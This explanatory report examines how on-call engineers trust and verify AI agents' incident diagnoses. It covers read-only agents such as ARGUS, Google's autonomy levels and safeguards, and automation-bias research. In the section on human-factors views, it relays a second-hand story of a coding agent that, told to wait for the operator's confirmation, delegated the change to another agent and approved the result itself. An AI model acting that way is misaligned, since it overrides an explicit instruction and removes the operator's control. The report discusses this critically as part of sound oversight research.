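# How on-call engineers trust and check AI diagnoses of incidents

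## What an on-call engineer does with an AI diagnosis

Companies that run online services keep an engineer on call to respond at any hour when a production service (one that real users depend on) raises an alarm. Many of these engineers are site reliability engineers, or SREs, whose job is to keep production services working. On-call engineers used to find out what had broken on their own, but a language-model agent can now start looking as soon as the alarm fires and propose a cause within minutes. An AI diagnosis is this proposed cause, usually with some evidence and suggested next steps.

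Few of these agents can act on what they propose. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six chose their own queries but could not change the running system, and two could change it within narrow limits. So in most cases a person still decides what to do, and can check the evidence, accept the conclusion or ignore it. That choice largely determines whether the agent shortens or prolongs an outage.

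### From the alarm to the mitigation

Zhao and colleagues define an incident as a period in which a service violates an operational objective or credibly threatens to. The engineer learns of it from a page, an urgent alert to a phone. *Being On-Call*, a chapter of guidance from Google's site reliability engineers, gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The limit is short because a service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter.

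Suppose an engineer is paged at three in the morning. Lindsey (2020), in *Optimize for MTTBTB (Mean Time to Back to Bed)*, describes the person who picks up the phone as dazed, with stress hormones spiking, and about to debug a complex system. The alert, KubeDeploymentReplicasMismatch, is a common one from Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. An operator declares how many copies of an application should run, and Kubernetes tries to keep that many alive. The alert fires when the number of working copies differs from the number declared.

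The missing copies are a symptom. To find the root cause, the fault that set off the incident, the engineer checks telemetry, the data a running system records about itself: logs (dated messages), metrics (numbers over time, such as an error rate) and traces (the path of a single request from service to service). Zhao and colleagues describe a new release of a payment service that never clears its memory. The service stalls, payments slow down, the checkout page retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further until the service breaches its objective. A restart helps for a while, but only going back to the previous release removes the cause.

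During an incident, users need mitigation, an action that stops the harm to them whether or not anyone knows the cause. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) lists the usual mitigations as draining traffic away, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity. It puts mitigation before the search for the root cause and measures the response by mean time to mitigate (MTTM), the average time from the start of an incident to the end of its harm to users. Google's SRE chapter *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers to ignore the first instinct they may have in a major outage, which is to look for the root cause. The immediate use of a diagnosis is therefore to help the engineer pick a mitigation that will work.

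### How the diagnosis arrives

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent of the same name, built with an industrial partner, whose steps are typical. When an alert appears in the incident channel on Slack, the software first gathers matching runbooks (written troubleshooting procedures) and records of similar past incidents. The language model then picks a query, reads the result and decides whether to query again. It can query cluster state, metrics, logs and the messaging system, but only with read-only credentials, so it cannot change anything whatever it outputs. An automatic check rejects a final report that lacks a minimum amount of evidence. The agent then posts a brief under the alert with a root cause and explanation, a list of evidence with its sources, numbered fixes, and a confidence label that reflects how well the evidence gathering went. *AI in SRE*,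 by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a comparable system at Google. Its agents intercept an alert, spend about two minutes on read-only queries and attach findings with links to the source data. Once someone declares an incident, another system adds a single likely cause and suggested steps for verifying it.

### One alert, three faults

Senja and colleagues tested ARGUS by planting faults in a test cluster, and three of their ten scenarios triggered the same KubeDeploymentReplicasMismatch alert. In one, the deployment specified an application image (a packaged program) with a tag that did not exist. In another, the readiness probe, the health check Kubernetes uses to decide whether a copy of the application may receive traffic, always failed. In the third, a container ran `head -c 100M`, but BusyBox's version of `head` does not accept the size suffix M.

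These faults look identical on the engineer's phone, and each would fully explain the alert. The reasoning "The tag is missing, so the copies cannot start, so the count is short" is coherent even on a night when the tag is fine and the health check is broken. An engineer who has seen three missing tags this month will find it convincing, and a model that relies on the alert's name could write it fluently.

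The faults leave different evidence in the cluster's recent events and the deployment specification, the file that declares how the application should run. With a missing tag, the events record failed downloads and the container never starts. With the broken health check, the container starts, but the events record failed checks and the specification contains a check that can only fail. With the bad suffix, the image downloads and the container starts, but the command exits with an error. In all three scenarios, ARGUS retrieved both the specification and the events and named the planted fault, after two, three and five queries. The researchers ran each scenario only once, so this demonstration doesn't establish an accuracy rate.

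A correct diagnosis can come with a wrong fix. For the missing tag, ARGUS suggested a command that queries Amazon's image registry, although the image came from Docker Hub, a different registry. The six on-call engineers the researchers interviewed doubted the suggested fixes far more than the diagnoses. A diagnosis can also be correct but incomplete. In a real incident at the partner company, ARGUS correctly reported that Kubernetes could not download an image, but not that a clean-up rule in the registry had deleted it. The agent had no access to the Amazon account, so it could not see the rule, and nothing in the brief showed that the cause was missing.

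### Trust, reliance and verification

Trusting an AI diagnosis, relying on it and verifying it are different things. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people use automated systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In an incident, trust is the engineer's belief that the AI diagnosis is likely to be right, and reliance is acting on it. Verification is another behaviour, in which the engineer tests the diagnosis against telemetry or other evidence before acting.

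Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but it doesn't determine whether they do. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. An engineer alone at night with an unfamiliar service and no better lead is in this position.

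In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in general, not on incidents, participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation. This is a moderate correlation, accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. One participant commented, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Such checking may explain some of the remaining variation, because someone who distrusts the AI but verifies a sound answer may well end up following it. A survey of how much engineers trust AI is therefore weak evidence of what they do with its diagnosis during an incident.

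### Four outcomes and two errors

An engineer can accept or reject a diagnosis that is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the brief lists a missing image tag as the cause of an incident. The diagnosis is right if the tag is missing, and wrong if the cause is instead a broken health check, for example.

| | The tag is missing (diagnosis right) | The health check is broken (diagnosis wrong) |
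|---|---|---|
| Engineer accepts | Corrects the tag; the copies start and the harm ends early | Changes the tag; the check goes on failing and the harm continues |
| Engineer rejects or ignores | Searches again for a cause already on the screen | Loses little more than the time spent reading |

Raees and Papangelis call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. In incident work, the term over-reliance fits better when a check could have caught the mistake. An engineer who accepts a wrong diagnosis that no available telemetry could have refuted is unlucky rather than over-reliant.

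Counting how often engineers accept a diagnosis cannot separate the four outcomes. If an agent is right nine times in ten, an engineer who accepts everything will usually be right, but will also accept every wrong diagnosis. Raees and Papangelis add that agreement may not result from the advice, since the person may already have reached the same answer. In their review, they found only 22 studies that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice, and 20 of those tested novices, so there is little research of this kind on trained engineers.

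Research on cockpits and control rooms has a longer record of how people come to accept wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes two kinds of resulting mistakes. A person makes an error of commission by following an automated directive without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence from other sources. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the automated aid did not report. The engineer who changes a correct image tag makes an error of commission. Restoring the deleted image and closing the incident without learning of the clean-up rule would be an error of omission, and the rule may delete the next image too.

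Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to report, and how often they follow its wrong directives. In the study, 80 students did a computer task that imitated parts of flying and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half the students had an aid that announced the events, and they knew that it could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, against 0.18 for students without one. On six others, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

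Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, with about 89 correct responses against 84, because the aid was right most of the time. They guessed that it was correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They relied on the aid too much when it was wrong, even though they underestimated its accuracy, so overconfidence in it can't fully explain their mistakes. The students had little at stake and no outage to end, and the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. In incident response, the pattern to look for is still better average performance along with a new kind of mistake.

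### Three depths of checking

"Checking" an AI diagnosis can mean very different amounts of work.

At a minimum, an engineer can read the diagnosis and judge whether it sounds plausible. This takes seconds and catches obvious errors, such as a diagnosis about a service the team does not run. It cannot distinguish between the three faults behind the replica alert, because each is a plausible explanation. Zhao and colleagues also point out that when models review their own output, a coherent explanation does not mean the diagnosis is correct.

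A more thorough check is to open the evidence the brief cites. The engineer follows the link to the log line, metric or event and confirms that it exists, comes from the right place and time, and supports the claim. This catches invented or misread evidence, but not real evidence that fits more than one cause. For example, an agent might blame an application bug and cite a string of failed health checks. The engineer would find those failures in the events, but if the health check was written to fail, they would appear even if the application were healthy.

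To find that out, the engineer has to work out what should be true if the diagnosis is wrong, then check whether it is. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes troubleshooting as forming hypotheses and looking for evidence that confirms or disconfirms them. Its ideal test has mutually exclusive alternatives, so that one result rules some causes in and others out. For instance, if an application server cannot reach its database, connecting with the server's own credentials can show that the database is not refusing connections. For the replica alert, a good test is to read the health check in the specification. If the check can only fail, the cited events are not evidence about the application, while a proper check would rule out the explanation that the check was rigged.

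This sort of testing takes the most effort, and it has limits. Google cautions that some tests only suggest an answer and that others mislead, as when a firewall blocks a test from the engineer's own machine that would have succeeded from the server. The agent may also have no access to the evidence, as with the clean-up rule, and then the engineer has to look beyond the brief.

### What time pressure does to the choice

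The engineer is under time pressure at all three depths. According to Google's on-call guidance, stress leads people to act quickly instead of thinking deliberately. Its example is an alert that fires for the fourth time in a week. An outside system caused the first three, so the engineer assumes that it caused this one too. The guidance draws on general psychology and the experience of Google's SREs and wasn't written with AI diagnoses in mind, but an agent could reinforce the same mistake. If its brief confirms the hunch, the engineer has even less reason to look further. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion can be less likely to scrutinise its reasoning.

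The layout of a brief also affects how engineers use it. ARGUS puts the incident title and root cause near the top and folds away the record of which queries succeeded and failed, so the quickest option is to read the diagnosis and judge whether it is plausible. Checking it more thoroughly takes extra effort, and *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites a review of clinical decision support that identified the user's verification effort as one of the factors that mediate errors from wrong advice.

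Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, who work at Google, unintentionally illustrate this in their walk-through of a simulated outage. The agent recommends a restart. The engineer reviews the plan, thinks it looks solid and approves it, but the restart fails. The agent finds only afterwards that this job is the only one failing in its part of the infrastructure, which points to the service's own program or configuration. It then traces the fault to a recent configuration change. An engineer looking for evidence against the restart might have compared the neighbouring jobs first.

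Still, approving the restart may have been reasonable. When an incident is hurting users, a quick and reversible action can be worth trying on a weak diagnosis, and if it fails, that is evidence too. How much harm a wrong guess does depends on the action. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that a rollback is generally safe but may be unsafe while the service is receiving a configuration change. An engineer with a few minutes to spare could sensibly approve a restart after reading the brief once, but use those minutes to look for contrary evidence before approving a rollback.

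## Three views of how far engineers should rely on AI diagnoses

During an incident, the on-call engineer decides whether to spend a few minutes checking the AI's diagnosis before a rollback. The company that installed the agent has already made a broader decision about what the agent may act on and how much of its work people will check. In their conference session, *Responsible Use of ML in SRE Work*, Nolan and Murphy (2025) treated that broader decision as a matter of professional responsibility. They asked what site reliability engineers can reasonably delegate to AI tools, and what they need to keep doing themselves and why.

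Engineers and researchers hold three main views. On the investigator view, the agent should collect evidence with read-only access, and the engineer should decide what it means and what to do. The human-factors view comes from research on how people work with machines in places such as cockpits and control rooms. Its holders doubt that a responder under pressure can judge an AI agent's output well, so they don't think leaving the final decision to a person is enough. On the track-record view, people can't check everything, so they should base their trust on measured performance and check an agent less on the kinds of incident it reliably gets right.

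Some people hold parts of more than one view. Google's engineers have built both a read-only investigator and an agent that takes action. At least one prominent human-factors advocate also wants agents to have read-only access.

### An investigator that cannot touch anything

An AI agent that can change a production system can do damage faster than anyone can stop it, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that its mistakes may spread further and faster than a human operator's. Without write access, an agent can at worst mislead the engineer or waste time. ARGUS gets its data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets language models request information from outside tools. Its read-only credentials prevent it from making changes even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

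This division of labour also suits the work, since the evidence for one fault may be spread across several monitoring tools and an agent can search them all within minutes. Senja and colleagues logged 82 queries by ARGUS across their ten planted faults, and 75 succeeded. The other seven failed because of missing permissions or credentials, not because of malformed queries, invented tools or misread results. They conclude that better diagnoses will come from connecting the agent to more data sources, not from changing the model. Adding sources is fairly safe when access is read-only, because the agent cannot change the systems it reads.

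Designers who hold this view try to separate evidence from guesswork. The instructions for ARGUS forbid any factual claim that the retrieved data do not support. The model must cite each item by number, list the signals it failed to retrieve, and write "Unknown" where evidence is missing. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a system in which statistical code computes some of the evidence from the logs and passes the exact figures to the model.

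Google's alert enrichment follows the same principle. Its agents query monitoring systems, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies. Papapanagiotou and colleagues limit them to about two minutes because any delay in mitigation is harmful. The system may suggest a cause, but its designers want it to provide verifiable facts rather than speculation, so it links to the source data.

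Some on-call engineers want the same boundary. Senja and colleagues interviewed six engineers, who all used ARGUS's diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but trusted its fixes less. One would have fully trusted a brief without any fixes, because "it would only be telling me what is happening, not what to do". The engineers were willing to give the agent more power after a long run of correct output. They would start with a list of permitted commands, then allow changes that can only tighten access. An engineer would approve actions before they run, and nobody proposed full autonomy. The researchers advise designers to deepen the diagnosis first, and to make proposing commands a separate function that someone has to authorise.

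The measured gap in quality between diagnoses and fixes is smaller than these interviews suggest. Raters gave the diagnosis full marks for correctness in eight of the ten test scenarios and gave the fix full marks in seven. The fix failed outright in two scenarios, while no diagnosis did. The briefs that the engineers judged came from those tests, in which ARGUS named the right cause every time, so their trust in its diagnoses is weak evidence of how they would handle a confident wrong one. Read-only credentials don't protect against a wrong diagnosis, because an engineer who acts on it can do the same harm that the credentials stop the agent from doing.

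### Why an AI agent makes a difficult colleague

The human-factors argument begins with this gap. Salter (2026), in *My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool*, recorded answers from two of its best-known advocates in software, John Allspaw and Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs. Long wants agents to have read-only access during incidents because she thinks any write access powerful enough to be useful is probably dangerous too. She also thinks responders are confused enough already without having to undo a strange decision that an agent carried out at machine speed. Long and the designers of ARGUS therefore agree about credentials, but they disagree about how well engineers can make the decisions left to them.

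Responders also have to evaluate their colleagues' claims, as Allspaw and Long both accepted when someone raised the point. Allspaw said that how much you doubt a colleague depends on your past experience with them, what they have said earlier in the incident, and how they explain reaching their conclusion. Long added that people have a deep intuitive sense of how to do this. A responder gives more weight to an engineer who has known the system for five years than to a new hire, and more to a quiet person who speaks only when sure than to someone who is "often wrong, never in doubt", a category in which Long includes AI.

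Tone also matters. In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident operations manager at the financial technology company Chime, points out that "I think we should do this" can be a guess or a firm recommendation, depending on the engineer's tone. Readers infer a tone from an AI's text too, but they learn little from it, because the AI sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

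Judging the AI's output also takes time. Salter quotes Long as saying that an AI's "wall of text" takes much more work to evaluate during an incident than a colleague's terse assertion. Four of the six engineers in the ARGUS interviews similarly complained that the brief was too dense to take in under stress, and they asked for a one- or two-sentence summary at the top. A summary would be quicker to read but would contain less to check, so it wouldn't solve Long's problem unless the reader had some other reason to believe it.

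Reed makes a broader argument about coordination, based on five things that people bring to joint work: autonomy (they can act on their own), authority (they have permission to do so), directed attention (they focus on one thing at a time), redirectability (a colleague can ask them to drop it and help with something else) and interpredictability (members of a good team can predict what the others will do). He thinks members of strong incident teams predict correctly 80% or 90% of the time. In his account, automation has autonomy and authority but lacks the other three, which are the foundation of coordination, so an agent in the incident channel may not be coordinating with anyone even if it is connected to everything.

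Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, sets similar conditions for a machine to work as part of a team. People and agents must be able to predict each other's actions. People must be able to direct the agent and see its status and planned actions, and the agent must help limit the effort of coordinating. Nash also argues against what human-factors researchers call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. Automation creates new tasks, such as finding out what it is doing. An engineer using a diagnostic agent may search less but now has to assess the agent's search.

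Reed gives the example of an operator who told a coding agent to confirm with them before changing a phrase. The agent handed the work to a second agent, then approved the result in the operator's place. In another of his examples, an AI assistant interrupted an incident discussion on Slack, unasked, to suggest that two colleagues were away from their keyboards and would be back soon.

In the third and most serious story, responders asked an AI during an incident to translate a small piece of Java code into Go, a language they barely knew. The new code caused a second incident, and Reed thinks it made the original one two to three times longer, though he acknowledges that he can't prove this. All three stories come second-hand from other incident responders, and none involves an agent used only for diagnosis. The first story still supports the case for read-only credentials, because the agent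 ignored an instruction to wait.

Reed also draws on Erik Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, the idea that people and organisations always balance time spent preparing against time spent doing and can't maximise both. Reed sees an incident as the result of a bet on efficiency that the company lost, and a responder whose first thought is that AI will solve it is making the same kind of bet again.

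The most quantitative support comes from a 2024 talk by Nash, who heads the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 incident reports. A keyword search for automation found 459 candidates, of which Nash analyzed 189. People had to intervene in 75% of those 189 incidents. So automation often leaves work for people, but the figure doesn't measure how often automation succeeds, because a fault that software repairs on its own may never be reported. The dataset also covers automation in general, such as load balancers and automatic retries, and the talk predates most of today's diagnostic agents.

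### Endsley's ironies of AI

Much of this thinking starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. She argued that more advanced automation can make the human operator's contribution more important. Endsley (2023) extends the argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. *Five AI paradoxes*, a feature on Endsley's article by Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, describes Mica Endsley as a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, best known for work on situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on around you, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

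The first irony is that artificial intelligence is still not that intelligent. Endsley argued that systems based on machine learning cope badly with novel situations and lack a model of cause and effect. This point is more dated than the rest of the article, which used an early version of ChatGPT as its example, because agents now find and repair faults in live test systems, as the tests of Devin Oncall described below show. The other four ironies get stronger as AI improves.

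The second is that people understand a system less well as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. They need a mental model of how a tool works to predict where it will fail. With AI, they have to build that model from experience, and it goes out of date when the system changes. An on-call engineer may learn that an agent is weak on network faults, but that may no longer be true if the team switches to a different language model the following week.

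The third concerns how people compensate for an unreliable tool. They normally pay closer attention when they think it may struggle, or act cautiously when they know they don't understand the situation. Both require people to notice their own ignorance, and Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies which found that how aware people were correlated very poorly with how aware they thought they were. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported greater complacency. An engineer who has just read a clear brief may likewise feel well informed about a system they haven't looked at.

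The fourth irony is that more intelligent AI is more obscure, so people find it harder to tell what its limits and biases are and when to use it. Companies often expect people's judgement to make up for an AI's weaknesses, but Endsley says this judgement isn't independent, because people tend to anchor on the AI's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it. This undermines the most natural defence of the investigator view, that the engineer provides a second opinion. An engineer who reads "missing image tag" before looking at anything else forms that opinion by starting from the AI's diagnosis.

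The fifth is that people find it harder to tell how trustworthy an AI is the more naturally it communicates. A language model writes fluently whether or not it has found the fault, so good prose doesn't indicate competence the way it does in a human colleague.

Endsley connects these to an earlier claim, the automation conundrum. The more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when needed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to relax checks as an agent's record improves, because the improvement itself makes people worse at catching the remaining failures.

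Endsley drew the ironies from research mostly on aircraft, vehicles and control rooms, and didn't test them on software incidents. Better design may also reduce some of them. Reed complains that nobody can ask automation what it is attending to or point it at something else. That is less true of Google's AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts and proposes or carries out mitigations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a screen that displays the agent's reasoning and lets the on-call engineer comment on each step or direct its focus. This makes the agent easier to redirect, but the engineer has to read more text during an incident to follow its reasoning.

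None of these critics wants to keep AI out of incidents. In Salter's article, Long thinks it could help in long-running incidents as a "thought partner" for responders trying to explain what the system is doing. Long would also like it to help incident commanders, who coordinate the response, work out whom to page and who has worked long enough to need a break. Reed wants AI to do the quick work so that people have time to be thorough. Above all, he asks that anyone who uses AI in an incident tell the commander. He says a commander who had known about the translated code would probably have found someone who knew Go.

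### Trust that follows a track record

The track-record view is based on the growing volume of work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI coding tools to multiply the number of software changes at Google by four or more. Reviewing every line would then lead to fatigue and "rubber-stamping", so they want people to review designs, intentions and policies instead. They extend the argument to incidents, saying that agents must carry out mitigations as well as recommend them if operating costs are to stay steady while development speeds up fourfold. This extension relies partly on an analogy between code review and incident response. More changes will probably mean more incidents, but reading a diagnosis is much quicker than reviewing a large code change, and the company gains more from doing it well during an outage.

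Giri and Raina (2026) argue in *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* that approval prompts "only add value when the decision is real". In one week of interactive command-line sessions, Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, requested permission before 15.8% of the actions it took with its tools, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned the requests off from the start. Amazon has since added an option in which a language model approves routine actions, blocks unsafe ones and leaves only uncertain cases to the user.

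As with accepted diagnoses, the approval rate alone can't show whether users had stopped reading the requests or nearly all the requests were fine. The rate also comes from coding work, not incident response. It does show how rarely a human check changes what happens, and supporters of the track-record view want to reduce the effort spent on such checks.

#### Google's autonomy levels

Google's approach is to extend an agent's powers in stages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels by how they divide the work between software and an engineer. Software does the monitoring at every level.

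| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Directs a response of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| L1, assisted | AI | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| L2, partial | AI | Engineer | AI | Engineer |
| L3, high | AI | AI, in specific well-defined scenarios | AI | Engineer |
| L4, full | AI | AI | AI | AI |

ARGUS is an L1 system, and the investigator view amounts to keeping the agent at that level until its performance justifies more autonomy. At L2 the agent prepares a mitigation and waits for an engineer to accept it. At L3 it acts alone within set limits, and the engineer may receive only a notification. An L4 agent would handle a whole incident, checking the effect of each action and trying something else if the first attempt failed.

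Under progressive authorization, an agent starts at a lower level and advances only for specific kinds of incident, after sustaining a statistically significant success rate on past cases. The step from L2 to L3 has the strictest requirements, because from L3 on, nobody approves actions beforehand. AI Operator, which has run on thousands of incidents, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

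Even when an agent has a good record, a separate control system checks each action before it runs. The system does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions already under way. If the risk appears unusually high, it moves the agent from L3 back to L2 and requests an engineer's approval. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent's actions at once. These safeguards limit the harm a wrong diagnosis can cause, but they don't make the diagnosis more accurate.

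AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a stricter version for AI agents in general on its architecture blog. Each agent has a trust score, and agents in the top tier, which covers scores from 91 to 100, get full access and are audited only afterwards. To enter a tier, an agent must stay at least five points above the tier's minimum score for a whole measurement period, so the top tier requires 96. The agent drops out as soon as its score falls to the minimum, or if its safety score falls too low. Agents therefore lose trust much faster than they gain it, much as colleagues do.

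#### What counts as a good record

An agent's success rate is only as reliable as the answers it is marked against. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade their answers bronze, silver or gold. Bronze answers are labelled automatically using rules of thumb, so an agent can be marked down for a correct diagnosis when the label is wrong. Human experts verify the gold answers. Since experts can't verify everything, Google has them review a sample chosen to cover different kinds of incident, then uses the results to calibrate a larger, software-generated silver set.

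Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A language model grades the reasoning, but the final mitigation has to match the verified answer exactly, so an agent that answers "roll back" gets no credit unless it names the right program and version. This test is more informative than asking engineers whether they found a diagnosis helpful, because people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In Salter's article, Allspaw recalls a 2025 study by the research organisation METR in which developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

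Google's method of collecting the golden answers has a weak point. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the software suggests which mitigations they applied, and the engineer accepts, modifies or rejects the suggestion. This spares engineers tedious work. But if Endsley is right about anchoring, a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is only nearly right, and the mistake then becomes part of the standard for judging agents. So the track-record view still relies on careful human checking, though only of a sample and after the outage is over.

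A record also covers only past incidents, so it gives the most evidence about common ones and little about a fault that nobody has seen before. Google deals with this by granting L3 only for well-defined scenarios and sending an incident to a person when the agent can't find the cause or the case falls outside its limits. This works if the agent can recognise an unfamiliar incident. The three faults behind the replica alert suggest that such an incident may not always be obvious, because a new fault can set off a familiar alarm.

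#### How Amazon's Kiro team uses its agent

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) is an account from a team that now relies on an agent for triage, which means deciding whether an alarm is real, what broke and who is affected. The team runs the service that carries requests from Kiro's users to language models. Each new ticket starts a separate agent session, which can use 107 written playbooks and an archive of earlier investigations.

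At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm indicated that one model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the possible explanations to two, a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and it recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis, weighed the two explanations and replied with a one-sentence instruction.

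Somarouthu thinks an agent is suited to triage because triage is a search through hypotheses and 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The agent can also do work that nobody would attempt by hand on a weekend night. A week earlier, an alarm had seemed to show a capacity shortage across a whole model. The agent matched every error to the record of where its request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers. That finding led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another team's software.

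The team trusts the agent because engineers can inspect and correct its work. Every claim links to the query behind it. When a judgement is ambiguous, models from three providers assess it in parallel, and the agent gathers more evidence if they disagree. If an engineer corrects the agent, the software stores the correction and supplies it to every later session. Somarouthu counts hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs. This is encouraging, but it isn't an error rate, because it leaves out any mistake that no engineer noticed. The learning process has also had faults, and at one point it accepted whatever text was pending as a lesson.

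The team still limits what the agent can do. It has read-only access to the AWS accounts it investigates, and people review any new playbook it drafts after an unusual incident. This is close to the investigator view, except that the engineer no longer investigates, but reads a finished brief and decides what to do. The agent also changes with every correction and new playbook, so last month's results came from a slightly different agent. Frequent retesting, like Google's nightly runs, is one way to deal with that.

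#### Handing over the pager

Nawaz Dhandala, the founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, goes further. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a podcast episode from November, he says he would give an AI agent the pager today but wouldn't have six months earlier. He would trust only a frontier model (one of the most capable available), not a smaller one running on the company's own machines. He seems to have changed his mind because the models have improved so quickly.

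Dhandala proposes that an agent investigate a failing cluster while the engineer sleeps, write a fix, and then wake the engineer to review and merge it. He would let an agent ship fixes on its own in a test environment, but he thinks production still needs a person. The engineer therefore stays on call, but is paged later and with a specific fix to review.

One of the hosts, Darin Pope, doesn't think he could hand the pager to an agent, and doubts that agents will be able to fix production entirely on their own in the next few years. An agent that encounters a missing value might add a check for it without investigating why it was missing. Pope also says that many teams have no test environment, or one that takes three hours to start. At OneUptime, an engineer woken at 3 a.m. to approve a fix may be seeing that part of the code for the first time, because the company's 22 engineers ship about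 half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it, though they do review architecture and database changes.

*Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the boldest results. Devin Oncall, an agent made by Cognition, found and fixed all 17 faults in SREGym-Lite, a benchmark of faults modelled on real incidents and planted in live systems. One customer, the investment platform AngelList, had the agent handle half of its incidents from start to finish. The benchmark result is strong but rests on only 17 faults. An agent that failed on 16% of such faults would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of that size.

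Rachleff and colleagues also report that agents in production still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper. Their remedy is to have a second agent, rather than an engineer, check the first one's reasoning for errors such as mistaking correlation for cause or dismissing contrary data. If this works, it would be the most direct solution to the problem of scale, though two agents with the same blind spot could agree on the same wrong cause.

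Nearly everyone arguing for the track-record view has something to sell. Dhandala's company sells incident management software, Cognition sells Devin, Amazon sells the Kiro tool that Somarouthu's team uses, and Google sells AI models and cloud services. These companies also choose which customers and incidents to write about. The critics have a smaller stake, since Allspaw and Long advise companies on incidents and Salter's employer, Uptime Labs, sells incident response training. The vendors' detailed descriptions of what their agents may not do are probably the most reliable part of their accounts, because describing limits doesn't help sell a product.

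### Five questions on which the views part

Supporters of all three views expect agents to be wrong some of the time. They disagree about what engineers do when that happens, and much of their disagreement depends on five questions that evidence could answer.

1. Do engineers check AI diagnoses before acting on them? The investigator view needs them to, because the engineer is its main defence against a wrong conclusion. On the track-record view, checking everything turns into routine approval.

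2. Do wrong diagnoses mislead engineers more than right ones help? Long and Reed think so, and Reed cites an experiment with nurses. Google reports that AI hypotheses shorten incidents on average.

3. Does cited evidence make engineers check or only accept? ARGUS and Google's alert enrichment both rely on engineers using the sources they are given. If people anchor on the conclusion first, a list of sources may do no more than reassure them.

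4. Do confidence labels help engineers decide when to check? A good label could stand in for what a colleague's history and tone of voice convey, but only if it reflects how often the diagnosis is right.

5. Do junior engineers lose diagnostic skill or gain it? Bainbridge warned that unused skills deteriorate, while Google's engineers consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially. An agent that explains an unfamiliar system might also teach a newcomer something.

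## Do engineers check AI diagnoses before acting on them?

On-call engineers say they check AI diagnoses to some extent, and that they check the suggested fixes more closely than the diagnoses. Very little published evidence shows what they actually do. Most of it is one set of six interviews, several surveys by companies that sell monitoring or incident software, and a few accounts of single incidents. Researchers have more directly measured how people correct AI output in related jobs such as security analysis, but the work and the time pressure are different there.

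Engineers' own accounts of whether they check AI diagnoses are weak evidence, because they are expected to check and so have a reason to describe their best habits. They may also not know their own habits. One engineer whom Senja and colleagues interviewed realised only during the conversation that they routinely scrolled past the start of an ARGUS brief to read a summary further down.

### What six engineers said about ARGUS

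The six engineers came from one on-call team at the company where the researchers built ARGUS. Senja and colleagues chose them to differ in seniority, experience and familiarity with AI. They had worked in the industry for about four to 18 years, and one had joined the company three months before. Two used an AI coding agent every day, while another declined to use any AI-written code.

Of the six participants, one handled about 30 incidents a month, another about 12, and the other four fewer than five. One of those four, a tech lead, now saw only the aftermath. Any view that all six shared therefore came mostly from people who seldom responded to incidents.

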